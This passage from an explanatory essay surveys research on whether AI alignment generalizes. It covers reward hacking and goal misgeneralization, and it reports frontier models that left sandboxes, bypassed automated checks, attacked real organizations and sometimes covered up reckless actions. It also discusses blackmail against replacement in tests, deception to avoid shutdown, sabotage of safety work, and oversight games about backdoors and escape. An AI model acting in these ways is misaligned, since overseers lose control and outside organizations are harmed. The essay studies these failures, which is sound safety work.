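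These curves show the effect of more optimization, not of a more capable model. When Gao and colleagues optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. They had expected the larger model to over-optimize faster. In the 2024 follow-up, smaller models relied more than larger ones on a simple feature, answer length. This evidence counts against a general rule that more capable models do more reward hacking. More capable models do more of it when the reward has a flaw that weaker models can't exploit, as on the highway ramp.

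### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that has no flaw. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only if it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

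The correct reward did not prevent this because training compares behaviours only in the situations that occur in training. Call a network that heads for the coin f₁ and a network that heads for the right-hand end f₂. On every training level,

reward(f₁) = reward(f₂),

so the reward gives no reason to prefer f₁. The two earn different rewards only on levels the agent has never played. Which one training produces then depends on the network's design, the training algorithm and chance, and "go right" may simply be easier to learn than "find the coin".

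In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. Chests were twice as common as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

In both games, the researchers created the new situation, but in two experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent created it by becoming good at its task. One agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping increased its reward, so its experience fitted the intended goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible equally well. Once it was competent, it cleared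 nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In versions where the trees could die out, it wiped them out and could not recover.

The other agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent that trained in episodes of 100 steps had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

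Language models can do something similar without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user what 6 was. The examples were consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking a question before answering.

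Most of these demonstrations were designed to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they reveal little about how common it is. They do show that checking the reward is not enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that flawed rewards and misgeneralized goals can also occur together. A developer who sees only the resulting behaviour may have trouble telling which caused it.

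### Reward hacking in a frontier model

Most of the experiments described so far date from 2022 or earlier, and they used small game-playing networks or language models far weaker than today's. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argued that correct rewards would become harder to write as models produced more complex work and got better at exploiting mistakes in the rewards. For example, if developers rewarded a model for creating popular software, it might learn to make the software addictive.

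Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic have since studied this in a far more capable model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), they trained a model the size of Claude Opus with a large amount of reinforcement learning in 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. An environment is a set of tasks together with the software that grades them. The researchers consider this training a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

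The model learned to cheat on these tasks, and then did worse things in situations that were not part of its training. In simulated cyber tests, it left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other organizations' systems to get the test answers, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to interfere with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice about biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint this training started from never carried out an unauthorized attack.

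The model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. They conclude that it pursues reward within a single task by whatever means are available. This is much narrower than a hidden plan to gain power, but it is worse than a bad habit on 80 types of task, because those means include any skill the model acquires later.

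The tests were simulations, and the researchers had deliberately left the environments hackable. A comparison with the starting checkpoint can't separate the effects of cheating from those of so much additional reinforcement learning. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents in which AI models carried out real cyberattacks.

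Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes earlier attempts to train misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Some succeeded, but small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Anthropic says this result may not apply to Mythos Preview because that model is much more capable.

### OpenAI's long-running model

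OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an example from actual use. It involved a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

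Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The new model often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The contest's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its method. Earlier models had also failed to reach GitHub, but they gave up on that part of the task.

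In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its assigned problem, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it bypassed the check. It openly described what it was doing and why, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

In these cases, as in the invented example, a longer run makes more actions possible. Even a small chance of getting around an obstacle on each attempt adds up over hundreds of attempts. OpenAI had designed its existing tests for shorter runs, and a test that ends after a few minutes would reveal little about a model that works for hours.

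But persistence depends on a model's inclination to get past a barrier as well as its ability to do so, and in this case both seem to have changed. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so part of the problem was that this skill had not kept up with the others.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
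- It trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because each step may look acceptable when the sequence is not.
- It made long runs easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model connected without good reason to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to connect to other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

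All of this is OpenAI's own account. It includes no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes, and OpenAI judged which failures were serious. The safeguards evidently did not cover all of its systems. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as METR reported in August 2026.

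### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic had reported a similar experience three months earlier. In its risk update, it said that the most concerning behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions had appeared during internal use in complex settings, not in its test suite. The model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. When Anthropic first allowed staff to use the model, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Monitoring during training had shown some loosely similar reward hacking, but it wasn't clear how that would carry over to real work.

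Anthropic attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralization and considers gaps in its training coverage an important root cause. It also suspects that mistakes in some training environments contributed. It added environments that penalize the model for taking access it had not been given, using destructive shortcuts, or going beyond its assigned task. These environments don't reward completing the task, because that might have taught the model to do the same things less visibly. All the severe incidents involved model versions that predated Anthropic's most effective training changes.

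The new training environments did not imitate the settings where the incidents occurred, so Anthropic takes the improvement in those settings as evidence that good behaviour generalized. This is encouraging because no developer can train on every situation in advance.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model at the time, but also as probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and its successor in one out of 50,000. If users give the successor ten times as many tasks, incidents double, and each may be more serious because the tasks are harder. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

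### Whether these are ordinary bugs

One could reply that these are ordinary bugs, which all new software has and which engineers fix as they find them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless. Many of the fixes have also worked. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another training method led an agent to the coin without new information about rewards, although the agent practised on levels where the coin had moved. The tree-chopping agent eventually corrected itself wherever the trees could grow back.

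During cyber exercises, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

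After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Researchers replayed the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fixing the configuration would have prevented the damage, but the models would still have been disposed to act this way.

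Later models do better, but the problem is not fully fixed. In a simulated version of the same exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it did find that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which is the sort of progress we would expect if the objection were right.

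Fixing bugs can be enough only if developers notice them. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. One of the incidents, in January 2026, went unnoticed until August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of known reward hacks, the monitor caught about 90 per cent. The hacks it missed included cases where a model did only the part of a task that would be graded. The deliberately misaligned model that Qi and colleagues trained would be even harder to catch, because it looked aligned in ordinary tests.

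The damage must also be small or reversible until the fix arrives, as it is in a video game and with most coding mistakes. Even the effects of OpenAI's harmless contest entry were not fully reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries built on it. If the model had published dangerous information instead, withdrawing it would have done just as little to stop others from using it.

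A fix has to work in situations other than the one that prompted it, including those that arise only when models become more capable. Moving the coin during training works because designers know that its position matters. Shah and colleagues point out that even in image classification, developers often fail to anticipate the variation that matters, and that many features of the world stay constant throughout training. A model's own level of ability is one of these features, since developers can't train today's model on options that only its successor will have.

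## Whether capabilities generalize further than values

For models to stay safe as they improve, good conduct has to carry over from one level of ability to the next. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that it won't, because he expects skills to carry over to new situations much more readily than values do. Other researchers have argued nearly the opposite.

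### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts that some AI system will eventually become very good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" and thinks that the system's good behaviour will fail at the same time. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Many kinds of training teach a system the same general lessons about how to think accurately and make plans that work.
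2. Those lessons also hold in new subjects, because the world corrects mistakes there too. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and bad plans fail.
3. Nothing comparable corrects a system's values. The same skills serve almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal can still predict and plan well.
4. At some point, a system will therefore become competent in many subjects that its training never covered, including some that would let it reshape the world.
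5. The good conduct it learned in training will not spread in the same way. Some of it will break down, because rules such as accepting shutdown get in the way of nearly any goal the system might have.

He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI system in games and simulations to let certain characters remove it from play, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the system still benefits from its training against wishful thinking, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it may deceive its operators to stay switched on.

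The system does not have to redesign itself for this to happen. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He also admits that he is mostly stating his position rather than defending it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, gave more of the reasoning behind premises 2 and 3 in another 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin". He wrote that when a system has a wrong belief, reality "hits back" through failed predictions, and training corrects the fault. Training has no similar way to correct a system that behaves well in every training case but would behave badly elsewhere. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, is a small example.

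### The comparison with human evolution

Both essays compare AI training to natural selection. Selection favoured humans with high inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well they pass on their genes, both directly and by helping relatives. It gave them hunger, sexual desire and other drives that usually increased their fitness. Humans later came to understand genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and kept enjoying food for its own sake. Their skills, however, carried over to new problems well enough to put people on the Moon, although selection had never favoured humans for their ability to build rockets.

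Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them, and only changes in their genes accumulate. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, then in a generation of 20 years it makes

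2 × 20 × 365 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 1.26 billion updates.

Natural selection updates genes once per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns is passed on, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Human abilities could therefore have grown rapidly once people began passing on what they learned, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

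AI developers spend most of their compute training one large model directly, so they don't throw away learning on this scale. Pope writes that to reproduce the human leap, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the system without reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks this would be a terrible plan even for a developer who cared only about capability.

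He also denies that contraception is an example of a trained system going wrong in a new setting. People alive today learned their behaviour from modern experience, not in prehistoric Africa, so people then and now are more like two separate training runs.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls part of his account of evolutionary history misleading. Some other animals also pass on what they learn, as when young chimpanzees learn to use tools from older ones. If many species have some culture, the existence of culture can't by itself explain why only humans' capabilities grew so quickly.

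Even if the account is right, it only removes one reason to expect a sudden leap in AI, without showing that a leap won't happen. As Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope is arguing that the human case does not support anyone's forecast. Pope himself thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expects alignment methods to survive such progress with ordinary engineering work. He compared eight of these methods with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. However, all eleven advances were far smaller than the change Soares has in mind.

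Others question whether evolution failed at all. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* counts humans as a success, and there are now more than eight billion of them, many of whom still want children. Whether evolution failed depends on what goal one attributes to it, and it had none. The comparison shows at most that the kind of failure Soares describes is possible, and gives little evidence of how likely it is in systems whose developers can watch for it.

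### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), reverses the claim about skills and values. His starting point was a remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. He gives several reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

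- Reward models are often small additions to a general model, and they work well without much training effort.
- A judge who is unsure about an outcome can simply assume that it is bad. An agent has to handle uncertainty in just the right way to get anything done.
- Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.
- People rarely mistake bad outcomes for good ones. More often, they don't know what they want or can't achieve it.
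- Small children know what they want long before they are able to get it.

He adds that people write about their values constantly, so language models learn them from ordinary text almost for free.

If this is right, a value can cover actions that nobody yet knows how to perform. Most people are firmly against engineering a plague, though they have no idea how to do it. A model that had absorbed this value would not need to be taught it again after learning enough biology to make a plague, which contradicts premise 5.

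But knowing what people value is a capability, which is different from being disposed to act on it. Soares expects models to become good at moral questions but says this would not reassure him. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" to generalize more than it helps acting on human values. In this view, an AI system could fully understand what its supervisors want without wanting it itself.

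Millidge concedes part of this. He does not fully understand how developers could instil values in an agent that acts partly from habit, and he accepts that a strong model may find errors in a weaker reward model if training optimizes heavily against it. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. His arguments are therefore stronger evidence that models can recognize good conduct in unfamiliar situations than that they will choose it.

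### Learning without supervision

In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to reconcile the two positions. He thinks the answer depends on how far a system learns on its own. In his account, open-ended progress requires producing new ideas, telling good ones from bad, and keeping the good ones to build on. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper can do all of this, and after a month they will know more mathematics. The language models of the time could produce ideas, but what they worked out in a conversation did not change their weights.

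While people do the selecting and storing, they can also judge each new option as it comes up. Millidge's argument applies well here because people can judge things they could not have done themselves. A system that did everything alone would keep creating options that nobody had given it feedback on. Experience would still correct its beliefs about those options, but nothing would correct its values.

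Byrnes prefers a different comparison to the one with natural selection. He imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago, gave them sensible drives, tested them in the Africa of the time, and returned today. The drives would still be there, but she would find people playing video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she had given them. Some drugs and contraception already existed during her tests, so she had some idea that people might work around their drives, but the details would surprise her. Whether the result pleased her would depend on aspects of her aims that she had never needed to spell out. This comparison avoids some of Pope's objections because the designer chooses the drives deliberately, as developers choose rewards.

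Developers have tools that she lacked, including supervision while the system works. Byrnes considers it an open question whether good motives would survive long periods of independent learning, though he leans towards pessimism. He expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, so developers might have time to respond, but he doubts they would use it well.

AI systems have become more independent since then. When Byrnes wrote, no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. In 2026, OpenAI's long-running model disproved one, but it kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox. Soares could cite that persistence as support, although Pope could reply that more training and monitoring reduced it. This case doesn't clearly test Byrnes's view either, because working on one problem for many hours is different from building up knowledge from one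 problem to the next.

### Bad conduct that spreads

Fine-tuning experiments provide more direct evidence on whether training shapes narrow habits or broad dispositions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to complete programs with insecure code. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, this training could make a model broadly misaligned, giving bad answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Here "emergent" means an unplanned effect of training and has nothing to do with model size. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they had not simply lost their safety training.

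Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. In one case, the researchers had to train only a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest possible addition to a network layer.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far such damage spread. They fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and the other had, with some of the rewards given for good conduct. All the tests score behaviour from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

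| Test | Change in the model without reinforcement learning | Change in the model rewarded for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a test of health advice | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

In the model without reinforcement learning, the damage was about as large on general questions as on medical ones. The model trained with rewards for good conduct also learned to give bad medical advice, but it kept most of its good conduct elsewhere. Because the first model had no reinforcement learning, the protection could have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from those rewards.

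A common explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, in pre-training, and later training makes some of them more likely. Training a model to give harmful advice makes it more like a character who would give such advice, and that character would also behave badly in other ways. Wang and colleagues, cited by Jagadeesh and colleagues, found patterns inside models that correspond to such personas. Strengthening these patterns increased misaligned behaviour on a wide range of tasks.

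In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied from question to question. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no good solution that learned the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved in general.

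Both sides can use these results. If a little training on insecure code can undo a model's good conduct on unrelated subjects, that conduct was shallow, as Soares would expect. But the damage could hardly spread so widely unless the model had learned some general idea of good and bad behaviour, as Millidge expects. The researchers also trained these models on bad examples, rather than making them more capable and testing whether their values still held.

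### Good conduct that spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct generalizes. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than one trained with the same compute on ordinary data. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and three tests showed a significant decline.

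In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating in programming. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large gain but still a low score. In another experiment, the researchers kept the conversations from several fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. The model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they reported, so the rewards seem to have mattered more than the subjects.

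Some of the improvement came from caution. The new model refused 24 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13 per cent for the ordinary model. But when the researchers compared only answers where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests that used data from real use, which makes it less likely that it behaved well only because it recognized a test.

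Good behaviour learned in training does not always generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared a model trained on 230,000 fictional documents in which AI systems behave well, a model trained on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third trained on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled them. On more realistic conversations and computer tasks, the two sets had mostly similar effects, and sometimes the model trained on examples of bad behaviour did better.

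Among other differences, one OpenAI study rewarded the model for its own good conduct, while the other had it read about the conduct of fictional AI systems. A model may learn about values from reading but adopt them only when training rewards it for acting on them. This would fit the objection to Millidge, but nobody has yet compared the two methods with everything else held equal.

Even when values generalize, they may not be the ones the developers intended. Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. One model's documents attributed them to a concern for affordability, and the other's to pro-American values. Anthropic then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of the preferences, and each generalized to the value from its own documents. The examples alone fit either value, as premise 3 would suggest. But the developers determined which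 value each model learned by explaining the reasons first, which natural selection could not do.

It is also unclear how far "good conduct" is a single trait that could generalize as a whole. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many alignment tests across OpenAI's models, one underlying factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on standard tests of ability. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ruan's models differed much more in size and the two studies used different kinds of tests, but they fit the idea that abilities are more strongly correlated with one another than values are.

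### Whether more capable models behave better

Newer models generally behave better in tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured seven traits, and the combined score rose from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5.5. Openness to correction, which Soares expects to fail, remained one of the weaker traits. Developers also improved their alignment training between these models, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of greater ability.

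The midtraining experiment comes closer to isolating that effect, because its later stages taught reasoning skills and included no safety training. During this training, the models' alignment scores rose on every conversation test except one, in which the model could blackmail someone who planned to replace it. This counts against the view that any gain in skill makes a model behave worse. However, the models were only about the size of o4-mini, and OpenAI notes that the training on documents could have made them better at recognizing tests.

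The result also depends on what training rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. The models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the same time as they learned to cheat. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned model when it appeared, but early versions had taken reckless measures in real work.

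### What would count against each side

Soares expects alignment scores to keep rising before the sharp left turn, so good results from today's models hardly count against his view. He acknowledges that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may see no convincing evidence until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if a scientific understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify those levels, but says he hopes to recognize them when he sees them.

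A more specific test would use systems that learn on their own for months in subjects their training never covered. If they gained abilities no one planned but still accepted shutdown, even when resisting would have helped them and nobody seemed to be watching, premise 5 would be much harder to believe. The same result would count against Byrnes's pessimism.

Pope expects broad new abilities to require equally broad training data. A sudden improvement across many unrelated subjects without such data would be evidence against his view. An advance in capability would also be evidence against it if the advance made existing alignment methods useless and ordinary adjustments could not fix them. Mythos Preview's cyber skills are not evidence against his view, because its developers had trained it heavily on code.

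Millidge's view would be hard to defend if models became steadily better at judging conduct while behaving worse themselves. The reward-seeking model that Qi and colleagues trained behaved somewhat like this, since it attacked systems it had described as real. But that was only one model, and its developers had deliberately trained it on tasks where it could cheat. A similar gap that widened across successive ordinary models would be much stronger evidence against the view.

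If moderately independent systems stopped behaving well, that would already be evidence against the optimists. Continued good behavior would be weaker evidence against Soares, because he could reply that the systems were not yet capable enough. That reply would become less convincing only as their abilities approached those he describes.

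## Training methods meant to hold as abilities grow

Developers have to train the next model before anyone knows whether good conduct will carry over to it. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that more likely. Supervisors could get help judging work they can't check alone, and developers could teach models the reasons for good conduct instead of a list of cases. Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or have AI systems redo the alignment work for each new model.

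### Weak supervisors and strong models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code followed the instructions or was safe to run. Methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems are called scalable oversight.

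One of these methods is debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who won. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge has to follow objections but doesn't have to think of them. The method therefore depends on judging being easier than doing. It could fail if the debaters cooperated to mislead the judge, or if some false positions were easier to argue for than true ones.

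Debate tries to improve the supervision. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervision is poor and hopes that the strong model will generalize beyond it. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested this with a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
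3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 90 per cent. If the large model reaches 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. If it does no better than the small model, the PGR is zero.

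The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were similar in size. When the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This last result matters most for alignment because developers use such predictions as the reward in training.

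Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, as they learned to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues countered this by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. No method worked in every setting. A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), agrees that the student should not train too long on weak labels, and adds that the supervisor has to generalize well.

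Human supervisors might do worse than these small models did. The students had trained on a great deal of text by people who could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to elicit a skill they already had. Skills beyond human level may be harder to elicit. A model trained on so much human writing may also copy human mistakes more easily than it copies a small model's mistakes.

### Oversight across a wider gap

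*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees widens. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. In Mafia, the villagers have to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional AI system tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to prevent it. In Debate, the judge is the overseer.

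The researchers rated the players by the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the two ratings are equal and a 9 per cent chance when it is 400 points behind. In each game, every model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

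The effect of capability differed a lot between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

A common proposal is to bridge a large gap in ability in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game, and the game gives the overseer a 200-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

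| Number of steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best here, but they barely improve on one. More steps make each contest easier and also add chances to fail.

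Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their fitted lines. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, 9.4 per cent in Wargames and 51.7 per cent in debate. The figure for debate is much higher only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The chances were lower at wider gaps.

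These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The games were simple, and the researchers prompted the models to misbehave rather than training them to. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. It does show that a chain of small steps isn't safe just because each step is small. Developers would have to measure how often each step fails.

### Teaching principles and reasons

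A developer who trains a model on thousands of examples of refusing dangerous requests hopes it will also refuse dangerous requests that were not in the training data. Training on principles is meant to make this more likely by teaching the model what the examples have in common.

In the original version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model answers a question, criticises its answer using a written principle, and revises the answer. The developers train the model on the revised answers, then apply reinforcement learning based on an AI model's comparisons of answers.

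OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024 for models that reason before they answer. The developers show a model the relevant safety rules and have it reason about how they apply to a request. They keep the examples that a second model rates highly, remove the rules from the prompts, and train the model on these edited examples, so it must learn to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

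Most of the recent evidence that teaching models reasons transfers better than teaching them examples comes from Anthropic. Its "agentic misalignment" test places a model in a fictional company, where it can, for instance, blackmail someone who plans to replace it. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. In 2026, when Anthropic described its new training methods, it reported that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had a perfect score on the test.

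To find out what kind of training helped, Anthropic trained a model on situations like those in the test, with answers in which an AI system simply did the right thing. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the answers so that the AI system also weighed the values at stake. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the rate to 3 per cent, although the situations and final actions were the same.

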